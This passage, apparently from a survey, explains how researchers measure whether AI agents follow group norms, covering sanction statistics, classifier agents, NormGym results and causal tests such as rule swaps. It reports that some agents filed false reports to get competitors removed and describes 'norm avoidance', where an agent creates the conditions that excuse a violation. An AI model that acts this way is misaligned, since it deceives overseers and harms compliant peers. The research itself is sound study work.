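| Share of zaps on violators by bystanders | $Z_B/Z_V$ | 65% | 10% |
| Agreement between two agents' classifications | $\kappa$, defined below | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Dividing the number of last apples taken by the number of opportunities to take one matters because Group 2's agents rarely came near a last apple, but when they did, they took it five times as often as Group 1's agents. Even a 5% rate shows restraint only if selfish agents on the same map take last apples at a much higher rate.

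The second and third measures need to be read together, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. An agent that zaps everybody in sight hits every violator, but most of its zaps hit non-violators. If it instead zaps one flagrant offender and then stops, it never hits the wrong target but leaves nearly all violators unpunished.

The log ratio is the most informative sanction measure because it compares the risks that a learning agent faces. In Group 1, an agent has an 80% chance of being zapped after taking a last apple and a 2% chance after leaving it. The first risk is 40 times the second, so the log ratio is $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$. In Group 2, the risk is 20% either way, so leaving the apple offers no protection. A negative log ratio would mean that punishment is more likely after compliance than after violation. If we treat the events as independent, the 95% interval for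 Group 1's risk ratio is about 25 to 64, but this interval describes only that group, not the training method.

The bystander share depends on who is nearby. If three of the four other agents are usually bystanders and all four are equally likely to fire, 75% of the zaps would come from bystanders, so Group 1's 65% is unremarkable by itself. Recomputing the log ratio using only zaps by bystanders would test for third-party sanctions.

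To measure agreement, researchers need to estimate how each agent classifies conduct. They could sort conduct into 20 kinds, such as taking a last apple, picking a green apple or walking past a full tree. They could then label a kind "punishable" for agent A if A zaps others at least twice as often after that kind of conduct as after other conduct. Invented results for agents A and B in each group follow.

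| Number of kinds labelled punishable by | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 3 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 3 |
| B only | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 15 | 13 |

In Group 2 the two agents agree on 14 kinds out of 20, or 70%, which sounds respectable. But each agent labels only a fifth of the kinds punishable, so two agents choosing at random at that rate would agree $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

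$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Group 1 gets $(0.90 - 0.68)/0.32 \approx 0.69$ and Group 2 gets 0.06. With five agents, researchers can average the ten pairs.

Researchers should compare how agents respond to kinds of conduct, not to single events. Once A has zapped an offender, B has little reason to zap it again, and scoring each event separately would count B's inaction as disagreement. Researchers should also choose the candidate rule before they score it, or choose it using one half of the log and score it on the other, because with enough candidates, some will fit any log by chance.

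### Zaps aimed at rivals and at cooperators

Agents also zap one another to get food, which can distort these measures in either direction. In the orchard, competition lowers the log ratio because a neighbour may zap an agent to take the last apple it has spared, but after a violation no apple is left to take. In Allelopathic Harvest, competition may raise the ratio because a player that has just eaten, and so looks like a free-rider, is probably standing among ripe berries that others want. Comparing only situations with the same amount of food nearby would reduce both distortions.

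Punishment can also fall mainly on cooperators. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game for groups of four language-model agents, each with 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep. The researchers fitted a line relating the punishment an agent received to its contribution. The slope was positive, at 0.62 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 for one with 7 billion and 0.41 for one with 14 billion, so agents that gave more received more punishment. The option to punish did not raise cooperation at any model size. A count of punishments alone could have been mistaken for evidence of active enforcement.

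People also punish contributors. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that this was widespread in public goods experiments across sixteen groups of participants.

Better compliance may not bring a higher return either. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, report an experiment with 7,100 people and 360 versions of a public goods game. Letting people punish one another raised contributions consistently, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Communication between players was the best predictor of whether punishment helped.

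### Agents that learn what their group punishes

The closest use of such measures in the grid games is in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023). Each agent has a second neural network, a classifier, that learns to predict what the group will punish.

1. Whenever one agent is in range to zap another, the game records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives these records for the whole group.
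2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the records. Let $c$ be what the potential zapper saw, $z$ be 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not, and $\Psi(c)$ be the predicted probability of a zap. Over $M$ records, the classifier minimises
$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum \big[z\log\Psi(c) + (1-z)\log(1-\Psi(c))\big].$$
3. An agent that zaps gets an extra reward $\alpha$ if its classifier gives a zap a probability of at least one half, and loses $\beta$ otherwise. Holding fire never changes its reward.

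In Allelopathic Harvest, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\beta$ was 0.4, compared with 1 or 2 for a berry. The agents shared no networks. The second game was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well in it only if players concentrate on cleaning the same kind. In both games, a player's colour shows the work it did most recently, and grey usually marks a free-rider.

Vinitsky and colleagues judged the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on zaps and the accuracy on non-zaps. Plain accuracy would be misleading because each training batch had up to 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps. A classifier that never predicted a zap would be right 97% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The trained classifiers quickly reached high balanced accuracy, above 90% in the run the researchers used to decide when to stop classifier training.

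This shows that zaps were predictable, but a norm requires more than that. Classifiers also predicted well in a control where their output had no effect on the agents. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early pattern may have been as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. Agents could produce that pattern without a shared idea of an offence.

The two "teaching signals" come closer to measuring a norm. Both are log ratios like the one above, but they use a player's colour as a proxy for its conduct. The first compares a player's chance of being zapped while grey with its chance while wearing the colour of the most common berry. The second compares the chance while wearing the colour of the second most common berry with that same baseline. When the first is high, zapping discourages free-riding, and when the second is high, it discourages planting the wrong colour.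 Vinitsky and colleagues report that classifier agents received more punishment for departing from their group's established colour, as they would if the group enforced it.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran 20 seeds of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up. In both games, groups with the classifier earned a higher collective return than ordinary learners. This return counts the reward lost to punishment but leaves out the extra reward for zapping correctly. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common berry took up more than half the field on average. The number of zaps did not noticeably change in that game and rose in Clean Up. Less zapping therefore does not explain the higher return, which the researchers attribute to a change in how the agents used their zaps.

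In some runs the group settled on blue berries, although half the agents preferred red and the other half green. If agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the extra reward strengthens the pattern. These runs are good evidence that a group's history can determine what its members punish.

The extra reward, however, builds in much of the agreement. All the classifiers learn from the same public records, and each agent earns more by zapping as its classifier predicts. Only what the agents agree about is left to be settled during the runs. A high $\kappa$ between these agents would confirm that the design works, but it would not show that selfish learners come to agree unaided. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) goes further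 by having every individual apply the same table of rewards and punishments, so $\kappa$ would be 1 before any learning took place.

In one variation, agents that learned only from zaps they had witnessed earned more than ordinary learners but less than agents with the public records. In another, Vinitsky and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Clean Up to 0.9, which is less than the value of one apple. The return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners.

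Colour was also an imperfect measure of conduct. In an earlier version of Allelopathic Harvest, once nearly all the berries were one colour, agents had little left to plant and turned grey when they ate. They learned to keep recolouring berries to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues changed the game so that agents in such a field rarely turn grey. Without that change, measuring compliance by colour would have given these agents a high score for useless work.

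### Using a judge to find violations

In a grid game, a few lines of code can detect a violation. Language-model agents break rules in less regular ways, for instance by inventing a product's features. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt therefore had another language model judge each agent's conduct separately from its reward.

The agents competed in three settings. Marketing agents were rewarded for the number of votes they won from simulated social media users, chatbots for the number of times users preferred them to a rival, and fishing agents for the number of fish they caught in a shared lake. After each run, the judge read the written norms and each agent's last three rounds of output, including its reasoning, and scored the latest round 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1 counted as a violation. An agent could therefore get a high reward and a poor compliance score,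 or the reverse.

Agents could also report one another, and a report could get the target removed. Ye and Steinhardt classed a report as accurate if the judge had flagged the target and false otherwise. The share of accurate reports corresponds to the share of zaps that hit violators. They also compared the share of violators removed with the share of compliant agents removed. Half the agents in each run were "bad" agents that the researchers had either prompted to compete aggressively or trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code.

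In the marketing and chatbot settings, when every report led to removal and the bad agents were of the second kind, compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators. These bad agents filed many false reports, and some wrote that they wanted to eliminate competitors. Giving less weight to agents with a record of false reports improved the results. In the fishing setting, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because a neighbour that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone. Agents that do not care about the rule can therefore sanction accurately. The bystander share cannot reveal this in a shared lake, because every agent is a victim.

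The judge can make mistakes, so Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a more expensive one. The $\kappa$ values below are calculated from their published counts.

| Setting | Agents compared | Agreement | $\kappa$ | Share of the second judge's violators that the first also found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 896 | 89% | 0.75 | 76% |
| Chatbots | 887 | 81% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Fishing | 480 | 81% | 0.62 | 76% |

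The cheaper judge produced more false negatives than false positives when identifying violators, so the reported violation rates are probably too low. But both judges were OpenAI models and may make some of the same mistakes.

This method measures compliance with norms that the researchers wrote and put in every agent's prompt. It does not show whether the agents share a classification of their own. It also labels an agent a violator for breaking a norm in any round, although an agent removed in round 2 has had far fewer opportunities to break one than an agent that stayed for all 15. Comparing violations per opportunity would be fairer.

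### Norms without sanctions

Five of the six measures depend on sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) show in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* that agents can learn and sustain rules without sanctions. Such a group would have $Z = 0$, and a researcher who relied on zaps would find no norm.

Their agents start from the assumption that everyone else may be following a common set of rules while pursuing their own interests. Each agent considers 68 candidate rules, such as "don't take an apple from somebody else's territory" or "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it". It gives each rule a starting probability of 0.05. When it sees another agent act, it updates its belief in each rule $\nu$ by

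$$P(\nu \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu),$$

where $P(a \mid \nu)$ is the probability that somebody planning under that rule would take action $a$.

In a made-up example, an agent standing next to the last apple walks away 90% of the time if there is a rule against taking it and 20% of the time if there is none. Each time an observer sees an agent walk away, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Four such observations raise the probability from 5% to about 96%, even if no agent has punished another. In some of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, an agent starts to obey a rule once it assigns the rule a probability of at least 95%.

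In one experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents that already followed five rules, in a game combining parts of Commons Harvest and Clean Up with marked territories. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, but it gave the rule that a farmer must pay a cleaner a probability of only 0.4 on average. The farmer often failed to catch up with the cleaner, and the newcomer took this as evidence that no such rule existed.

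Rules could also outlast the agents that first held them. When new agents regularly replaced old ones, a prohibition on picking apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but groups lost obligations even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so agents had fewer chances to see it carried out.

This is a serious objection to treating sanctions as the only sign of a norm, but it is limited because the agents have a built-in motive to obey. They lose 1 point, the value of an apple, for breaking a prohibition they are sure of. Agents that learn only from the game's reward lack this motive and need another reason to leave a tempting apple alone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that sanctions become important when designers cannot control what agents want. Their agents share a classification and act on it, so they meet two of the three conditions for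 norm-following. They meet the remaining condition, on sanctions, only if they would also punish an offender. One of the 68 candidate rules was "If another agent violated a norm, sanction them."

A log of zaps can also leave out milder forms of disapproval. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) counts any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval as a sanction, and stresses its effect on those who see it or hear about it later. If agents can talk, researchers should therefore count complaints and gossip as well as fines.

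### Reading out beliefs about rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead look directly at what each agent believes. Each agent assigns a probability to every candidate rule, so researchers can compare the rules it accepts with the rules in force. After 300 steps with five rules in force, the newcomer had accepted 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were among those five.

Agents' beliefs can also be used to measure agreement. If three agents assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 to a rule, the ordinary average is 0.66, which could suggest moderate support. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is only 0.21 because one low value pulls it down sharply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tracked both averages in groups of three that began with no rules. The ordinary average rose gradually as some agents came to believe in a rule, and the geometric mean then rose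 steeply as the rest came to believe in it too.

Many of the rules that emerged had no use. One was a rule against moving while facing east, apparently present in about 6 of 13 runs. A measure based on return would not have detected it.

Most trained networks contain no list of rules with probabilities. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers are a partial substitute, since researchers can show them a scene and read the disapproval they predict. Language models can state a belief in words. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as a required direction of walking, and had it write down its current guess at the rule and its confidence at every step. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to act on its final guess in new situations.

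Li and colleagues score task completion separately from completion without any violations. The best language model completed the task without violations in 55.3% of test episodes. They also told one model the rule outright to test whether failures came from not knowing the rule or not following it. A stated belief needs this kind of check because a model can describe a rule correctly and still break it, or obey it for an unrelated reason.

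### When nobody breaks the rule

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer accepted so many false rules partly because some situations hardly ever arose. It came to believe that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody had broken this supposed rule, but only because the cleaners kept the river cleaner than that. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A researcher who counts violations without counting how often agents had the opportunity to commit them makes the same mistake.

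The violation rate is also more uncertain when there were few opportunities for violations. By the bound used earlier for successful training runs, the true rate is probably below 0.3% if there were no violations in 1,000 opportunities, but it could be as high as 26% if there were none in 10.

Agents may also create the conditions that excuse them. Suppose a group allows an agent to take a tree's last apple if nobody else feeds there. An agent could chase its neighbours away and then take the apple, and the log would show no violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this "norm avoidance" and proposes counting the act as non-compliance when the agent caused the exception. Researchers could apply this to the orchard log by checking who drove the neighbours off.

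Successful enforcement causes a different problem, because these measures can't distinguish a group whose norm works perfectly from a group without one. If every agent obeys, $V$ is 0, so the share of violations that led to a zap and the log ratio are both undefined. The only zaps left may be fights over food, in which case the share of zaps that hit violators is also 0.

The agents themselves may forget the rule in the same way. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifiers after a set number of steps. When the classifiers kept learning in Clean Up, collective return rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once agents stopped doing what the group punished, the classifiers had no more examples of it and forgot how to recognise it, so the behaviour came back. They also suggest that random zaps at cooperators early on may have taught the classifiers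 to recommend punishing cooperation.

Researchers can recover some of the missing evidence by computing the measures throughout training. If a group's norm grew out of punishment, the log ratio should be high while violations are still common, and violations should then become rarer. In a group that never had enforcement, violations would become rarer without the log ratio first being high. If a group has already stopped breaking the rule, researchers have to introduce violations. Li and colleagues do this by including at least one background agent that breaks the rule while the newcomer is learning. They also design every test episode so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the rule, which gives the newcomer a chance to violate it each time.

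## What happens when the classification itself is changed?

If a group has always punished taking the last apple, its log contains no episode in which taking it was permitted, so nobody can tell from the log whether the agents would have behaved differently if it had been. Comparing several groups helps only partly, because groups that punish different things may also differ in other ways.

Statisticians distinguish $P(X \mid C)$, how often conduct $X$ occurs in groups that happen to have classification $C$, from $P(X \mid do(C))$, how often it would occur if researchers set the classification to $C$ themselves. The claim that agents follow norms is about the second quantity. To estimate it, researchers have to change what is punishable without changing the physical game, so that apples regrow as before and every berry gives the same reward. The agents' total rewards may still change, but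 only because agents are now zapped for different acts.

### Swapping the forbidden act

Allelopathic Harvest suits a swap because red and green are physically equivalent there. If a group punishes planting green, researchers could proceed as follows.

1. Count how often agents plant green when they have the opportunity, and how often others zap those that do.
2. Make red punishable and green permitted. If the game displays the rule, change the display. If it does not, add scripted agents that zap red planters.
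3. Give comparison groups a sham change, in which the display goes blank and then shows the old colour again, or the scripted agents zap green planters, as the group already did.
4. Repeat the counts, starting from the first step after the change.

The sham change is necessary because any disturbance can upset trained agents. The results below are invented.

| | Before | After a swap | After a sham change |
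|---|---|---|---|
| Green planted, per opportunity | 4% | 52% | 9% |
| Green planters zapped | 70% | 15% | 62% |

The swap raised green planting by 48 points and the sham change raised it by 5, so 43 points are due to the classification. The corresponding effect on zaps is a fall of 47 points. If planting had changed but zaps had not, the agents would have adapted to the new punishments without changing what they themselves punish.

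When a display shows the classification, researchers can stop all learning before they change it, so any change in behaviour must come from agents reading the display. This is a fair test only if the display varied during training. The best version leaves one colour out of training. If agents trained with red and green displays also enforce a blue one the first time they see it, they have learned to consult the display rather than just memorising two habits.

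### A rule on display

*Altared Environments*, which Rakshit Trivedi and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop, comes closest to this design. Sixteen agents learned independently in a version of Allelopathic Harvest. A zap always reduced its target's reward by 10, but its effect on the agent that fired depended on the experimental condition.

| Condition | Altar | Reward for zapping a red player | Reward for zapping any other player |
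|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | None | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | Red | −10 | +10 |

The rewards from zapping were the only way for agents under the hidden rule to discover that red was approved. Agents in the altar condition could also walk onto the altar, which stored its colour in an initially empty memory slot.

Halfway through an episode, more than 95% of the field was one colour in both conditions with a rule, while the agents without a rule failed to agree on a colour. But most agents were planting red with the altar, while several under the hidden rule were free-riding or planting another colour. During training, correct zaps became more frequent with the altar, whereas agents under the hidden rule largely stopped zapping. Incorrect zaps became rarer in both conditions.

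These differences do not show that the agents followed the altar, because it was red in every episode. An agent that had learned to zap anyone who isn't red would behave exactly like one that had learned to zap anyone whose colour differs from the altar's, so training would reward both equally. If the altar were green, the first agent would keep zapping green players, but the second would start zapping red ones. *Altared Environments* leaves altars with changing content to future work.

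The constant colour also makes the altar's benefit hard to explain. Agents were rewarded for zapping non-red players in every episode, so they could learn the whole rule from those rewards, and the altar added no information. It may have made learning easier indirectly. The benefit could also be due to chance, since the paper does not say how many independent runs it covers.

The payments limit the comparison with free sanctioning. A correct zap earned an agent as much as five berries of its favourite colour, so agents had a reason to hunt for non-red players whether or not anyone disapproved of them. Agents without a rule earned nothing by zapping. Groups with a rule therefore had both the rule and a payment for enforcing it, and either could explain why they did better. The comparison between the altar and the hidden rule is cleaner because the payments were the same. Even there, a "correct"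 zap could hit a player that had turned grey after eating in a field with hardly anything left to plant.

*Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version, then under review, in which the altar does change. Seven agents play Commons Harvest with six patches of apples, two each in a red, a blue and a green zone. One zone at a time is approved, and an agent gains a net 10 for zapping somebody who harvests elsewhere. When the approved zone runs low, the game approves another. When all three are low, the altar turns yellow and nobody should harvest. Agents with an altar earned a significantly higher return, depleted the patches less and zapped correctly more often than agents that faced the same changing rule without one. They also learned to visit the altar regularly.

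The classification does change in this version, but the physical game changes with it. The game picks the approved zone with a probability proportional to the number of apples in it, so a new colour on the altar usually means that apples are plentiful in that zone. An agent with no interest in rules could visit the altar just to find food. Researchers could remove this incentive by switching the colour at random times between zones with equally many apples. Hadfield and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to punish according to whatever colour the altar shows, rather than one fixed colour.

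### Adding an arbitrary rule

Agents may have several reasons to spare a last apple. An arbitrary rule is one that agents have no reason to follow apart from the rule itself, such as the extra taboo Köster and colleagues placed on a harmless berry. Suppose every tree in the orchard has a striped tile and a dotted tile beside it, and agents can reach the apples equally well by crossing either tile.

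1. Confirm that agents in ordinary groups step on both tiles about equally often.
2. For each new group, toss a coin to decide which tile is forbidden.
3. Have scripted agents zap anyone that steps on the forbidden tile, and remove them partway through training.
4. Let the group continue to learn, and record which tile its members avoid and which steps they punish.

If the rule assigned by coin toss were unrelated to the tile a group ends up avoiding, at least eight out of ten groups would match their rule by chance about 5% of the time, and at least nine would about 1% of the time.

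If the residents keep avoiding a tile after the scripted agents are gone, this may be only a habit left over from being zapped. It would be a stronger result if the residents took over the zapping themselves. Selfish agents have little reason to do so, since nobody benefits when others avoid a tile, so it would not be surprising if they didn't.

Researchers can test what a group is capable of by giving it an arbitrary rule. But a group that learns to enforce a rule about tiles may still leave the last apples uneaten for an unrelated reason, so researchers also have to change the rule that supposedly explains the original cooperation.

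### Forcing a violation

In ordinary play, agents mostly break a rule when something else is unusual too. For example, an agent may take a last apple because food is scarce, and scarcity could also be why its neighbours fire at it. Researchers can avoid this confound by choosing the offence themselves, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a price cut.

1. Stop all learning, and pick an agent and a moment at random.
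2. Override the agent's choice for just long enough to make it commit the offence, then return control to its own policy.
3. Record whether agents that lost nothing by the offence zap the offender within the next 20 steps.
4. At other random moments, force a permitted act that looks similar.

The tiles are useful here because stepping on one harms nobody, so every witness is uninvolved and any zap is a third-party sanction. Agents behind a wall, which cannot see the offence, provide another comparison. If they zap the offender as often as witnesses do once it comes into view, the zaps are not a response to the offence.

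Residents may still be reacting to unfamiliar behaviour, because forbidden acts are usually rare. In a game with a display, researchers can solve this by combining the forced violation with a swap. Right after the display changes, stepping on the striped tile is as rare as before but now permitted. The invented percentages below show how often witnesses zap an agent forced onto the striped tile.

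| | Striped tile forbidden | Just after the display permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses follow the display | 60% | 8% |
| Witnesses react to rare behaviour | 60% | 60% |

### Adding a newcomer that must learn the rule

Researchers can replace a member of the group to test how residents react to a newcomer and whether the newcomer learns from them. If the group has a rule, the newcomer should be able to infer it from the group's sanctions.

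1. Check that the newcomer can do the physical task and that it breaks the rule when alone.
2. Let it live in the group for a fixed period, where others may zap it and it can watch them zap one another.
3. Stop its learning and give it new tasks in which the easiest route breaks the rule.
4. Put an identical newcomer into a group with a different rule and compare the two.
5. Show each newcomer an offence by somebody else, and see whether it joins in the punishment.

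*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) used a newcomer to separate an announced rule from an enforced one. In its farming village, chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The newcomer is a language-model agent whose only instruction is to be a good citizen.

In the first experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers all picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed him. An ordinary language-model agent kept picking a large share of apples. Sarkar and colleagues also tested an agent with an added module. The module predicts whether the community will criticise an action, compares that prediction with what each chieftain would criticise, and gives more weight to chieftains whose views match the community's. With one villager, this agent still picked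 apples, but with five it practically stopped. In the second experiment, several chieftains competed and the villagers enforced only one chieftain's instructions. The agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while the ordinary agent often failed to settle on it.

Each trial had only three repeats, and the harvest had no modelled payoffs. Still, the first experiment shows a weakness in any test that only changes a display. An agent that obeys a new sign at once may be obeying signs in general. Researchers therefore need to change the sign and the enforcement separately, keeping the other the same each time. Only an agent that follows the enforcement in both cases is responding to the group.

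### Hidden norms in NormGym

NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, is the largest newcomer test so far. It has ten layouts, such as a café, a bank and a library, with six to ten agents in each. All agents except the newcomer follow scripts. The newcomer has to reach a place, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 per step and 5 per collision.

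The community has one of 50 hidden norms, which fall into four families:

- *Access* (12 norms): where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- *Procedure* (11): how or when agents may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- *Coordination* (16): what shape the queue at the counter must have, such as a zigzag.
- *Allocation* (11): how agents share space. For example, agents in orange shirts may have to sit at the top left.

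Nothing physically prevents a violation. When an agent commits one, the game marks it with a red cross that everyone can see. If the offender is the newcomer, it also loses 20, which cancels the reward for both goals.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and then uses its final guess at the norm in six test episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. Task success gives half a point for each goal. Joint success requires both goals and no violations. A scripted planner with no information about the norms completed every task but scored zero on joint success.

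Li and colleagues tested three leading language models and four small open ones. They also trained two kinds of reinforcement learner from scratch on each norm for a million steps, and had 50 people play. The table gives percentages for the café. Every column except the last shows joint success.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
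| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 90.3 |
| Best small model (Ministral-3-8B) | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 49.7 |
| Better reinforcement learner | 44.4 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Best person on each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 99.7 |

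The human row covers 25 of the norms and reports the best performance on each, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well a typical person does. Claude Opus 5 fell only to 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 40.7% in layouts they had not seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to achieve joint success in 56% of episodes. Telling it the norm raised joint success by 46.7 percentage points, which suggests that its main difficulty was discovering the norm. It completed most of its tasks whether or not it was told the norm.

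The reinforcement learners show why the two scores have to be separate. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed 98–100% of their tasks but had a joint success of only 6.7% or 8.7%, depending on the network. With the penalties, joint success rose only to 8.0% and 12.7%, while task success fell to 10.7% and 16.0%. The penalised agents waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited on every step. Under a simple count of violations, those episodes would have scored as perfect compliance.

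Li and colleagues also traced how the language models' stated beliefs changed. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the belief only when the game penalised one of its own moves. Most people, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

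Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was simply copying other agents. On eight norms the model had mastered, they gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit that nobody punished, such as pausing after every move. The model's score stayed perfect on six norms and fell on two about forbidden doors. In one of those two cases, it treated the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing. Its success therefore does not come from simply copying what everyone does, though common habits can mislead it.

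NormGym can assign any of the 50 norms to the same café, which amounts to a swap between communities. The better models' behavior clearly depends on which norm is in force. But the norm never changes within an episode, the game issues the sanctions, and the newcomer cannot sanction anyone. The benchmark therefore tests whether an outsider can learn a classification, not whether a group of learning agents would produce or enforce one.

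### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists the expected results of the four tests under a shared classification and under each rival explanation. These expectations are based on the assumptions that only one explanation applies in each case and that the agents notice the change.

| Explanation | Swap the forbidden act | Add an arbitrary rule | Force a violation | Add a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
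| Shared classification | Conduct and zaps both follow the new rule | Agents avoid the act and zap those who do it | Uninvolved witnesses zap the offender | It learns the rule from sanctions and may start to enforce it |
| Reciprocity | No change, since the same acts still help or harm partners | No lasting effect, since the act harms nobody | Only victims retaliate, or they pass the harm on | It learns to return what each partner does |
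| Layout | No change on the same map | No lasting effect | No response to the offence as such | It learns the same restraint without being zapped |
| Identical or co-trained policies | No change | No lasting effect | No response, or the same response to any unfamiliar act | A copy fits in at once, and an outsider does badly even if it complies |
| Shaped rewards | No change if the added term ignores the rule | No lasting effect | Zaps depend on who has earned more | It free-rides if it lacks the added term |
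| Luck or unfinished training | No change related to the rule | No lasting effect | Different responses in different runs | It finds a profitable violation and nobody punishes it |

The entries for identical policies need a qualification, because five copies of a language model that can read a sign would all obey a new sign and pass the swap test. Researchers should also test a mixed team.

No single column is enough to establish norm-following. A group that merely dislikes unfamiliar behaviour could zap an agent that was forced to commit the forbidden act, and agents that obey every sign could pass the swap test. A rival explanation is much less likely to match the first row in every column, because the researchers choose the forbidden act at random and those explanations give agents no reason to track that choice.

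### Slow change and ordinary reward learning

A swap also changes what agents experience, and an agent that learns only from its own rewards will adapt in time. Suppose an agent values taking a last apple at −9, because the apple pays 1 and the zap that always follows costs 10. It values a green apple at 1. Researchers then swap the two, so that others punish green apples and ignore last ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's values after $n$ tries at each act are

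$$V_{\text{last}} = 1 - 10 \times 0.9^n, \qquad V_{\text{green}} = -9 + 10 \times 0.9^n.$$

The value of a green apple drops below zero at the second zap, but the value of a last apple rises above zero only at the 22nd unpunished try. If the agent tries a last apple at one opportunity in twenty, reaching the 22nd try takes about 440 opportunities. The agent's behavior eventually fits the new classification, although it has only learned how much reward each act brings.

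In this example, the agent needs 11 times as many tries to drop the old avoidance as to acquire the new one. This asymmetry helps to identify reward learning, because an agent that looked up the classification would change both behaviors at once.

However, a slow change in behavior is not evidence against a norm. When a classification is informal, agents can learn that it has changed only from what happens to them and to others, and people also keep avoiding things that nobody minds any longer. Since a slow response is compatible with both explanations, researchers have to look at what the agent had experienced by the time its behavior changed.

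The clearest case is an agent that changes its behaviour before anyone has zapped it under the new rule. In the altar game, researchers could switch the altar's colour and suspend all rewards for zapping for the next few hundred steps. Any immediate shift in who zaps whom would have to come from the altar. In a game without a display, they could let an agent watch others get zapped for taking green apples while it has no chance to take one itself. NormGym's results suggest that many agents would find it hard to learn by watching, since even the best language models learned mainly from their own penalties.

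A second check is whether an agent that learns to follow a rule also starts to enforce it. If the same classification guides both behaviors, an agent that has learned to avoid green apples because others zapped it should also become more likely to zap others for taking them. Reward learning alone gives no reason to expect this, unless zapping increases the agent's reward.

Li and colleagues report some evidence on the reverse question, whether learning to judge others leads an agent to behave well itself. They trained a small language model to judge whether another agent's move broke a norm. Its accuracy on norms it had not trained on rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success as a newcomer stayed at zero. Training it both to judge and to act raised joint success to 13.7%. The model trained only to judge had a task success rate of just 23.5%, so its failure may partly reflect trouble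 getting around the café.

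## What do papers report, and what should they report?

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group whose members have conflicting interests, and introduced four measures. Researchers still use these in the orchard and river games, along with several newer ones. Anyone can calculate them from a log of ordinary play, but none shows whether agents complied with a rule.

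### Measures of what a group achieves

Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s return in an episode of $T$ steps, $t_i$ the average step at which it gets a positive reward, and $D_i$ the number of steps it spends out of play after zaps. For $N$ agents, the four measures, averaged over episodes, are

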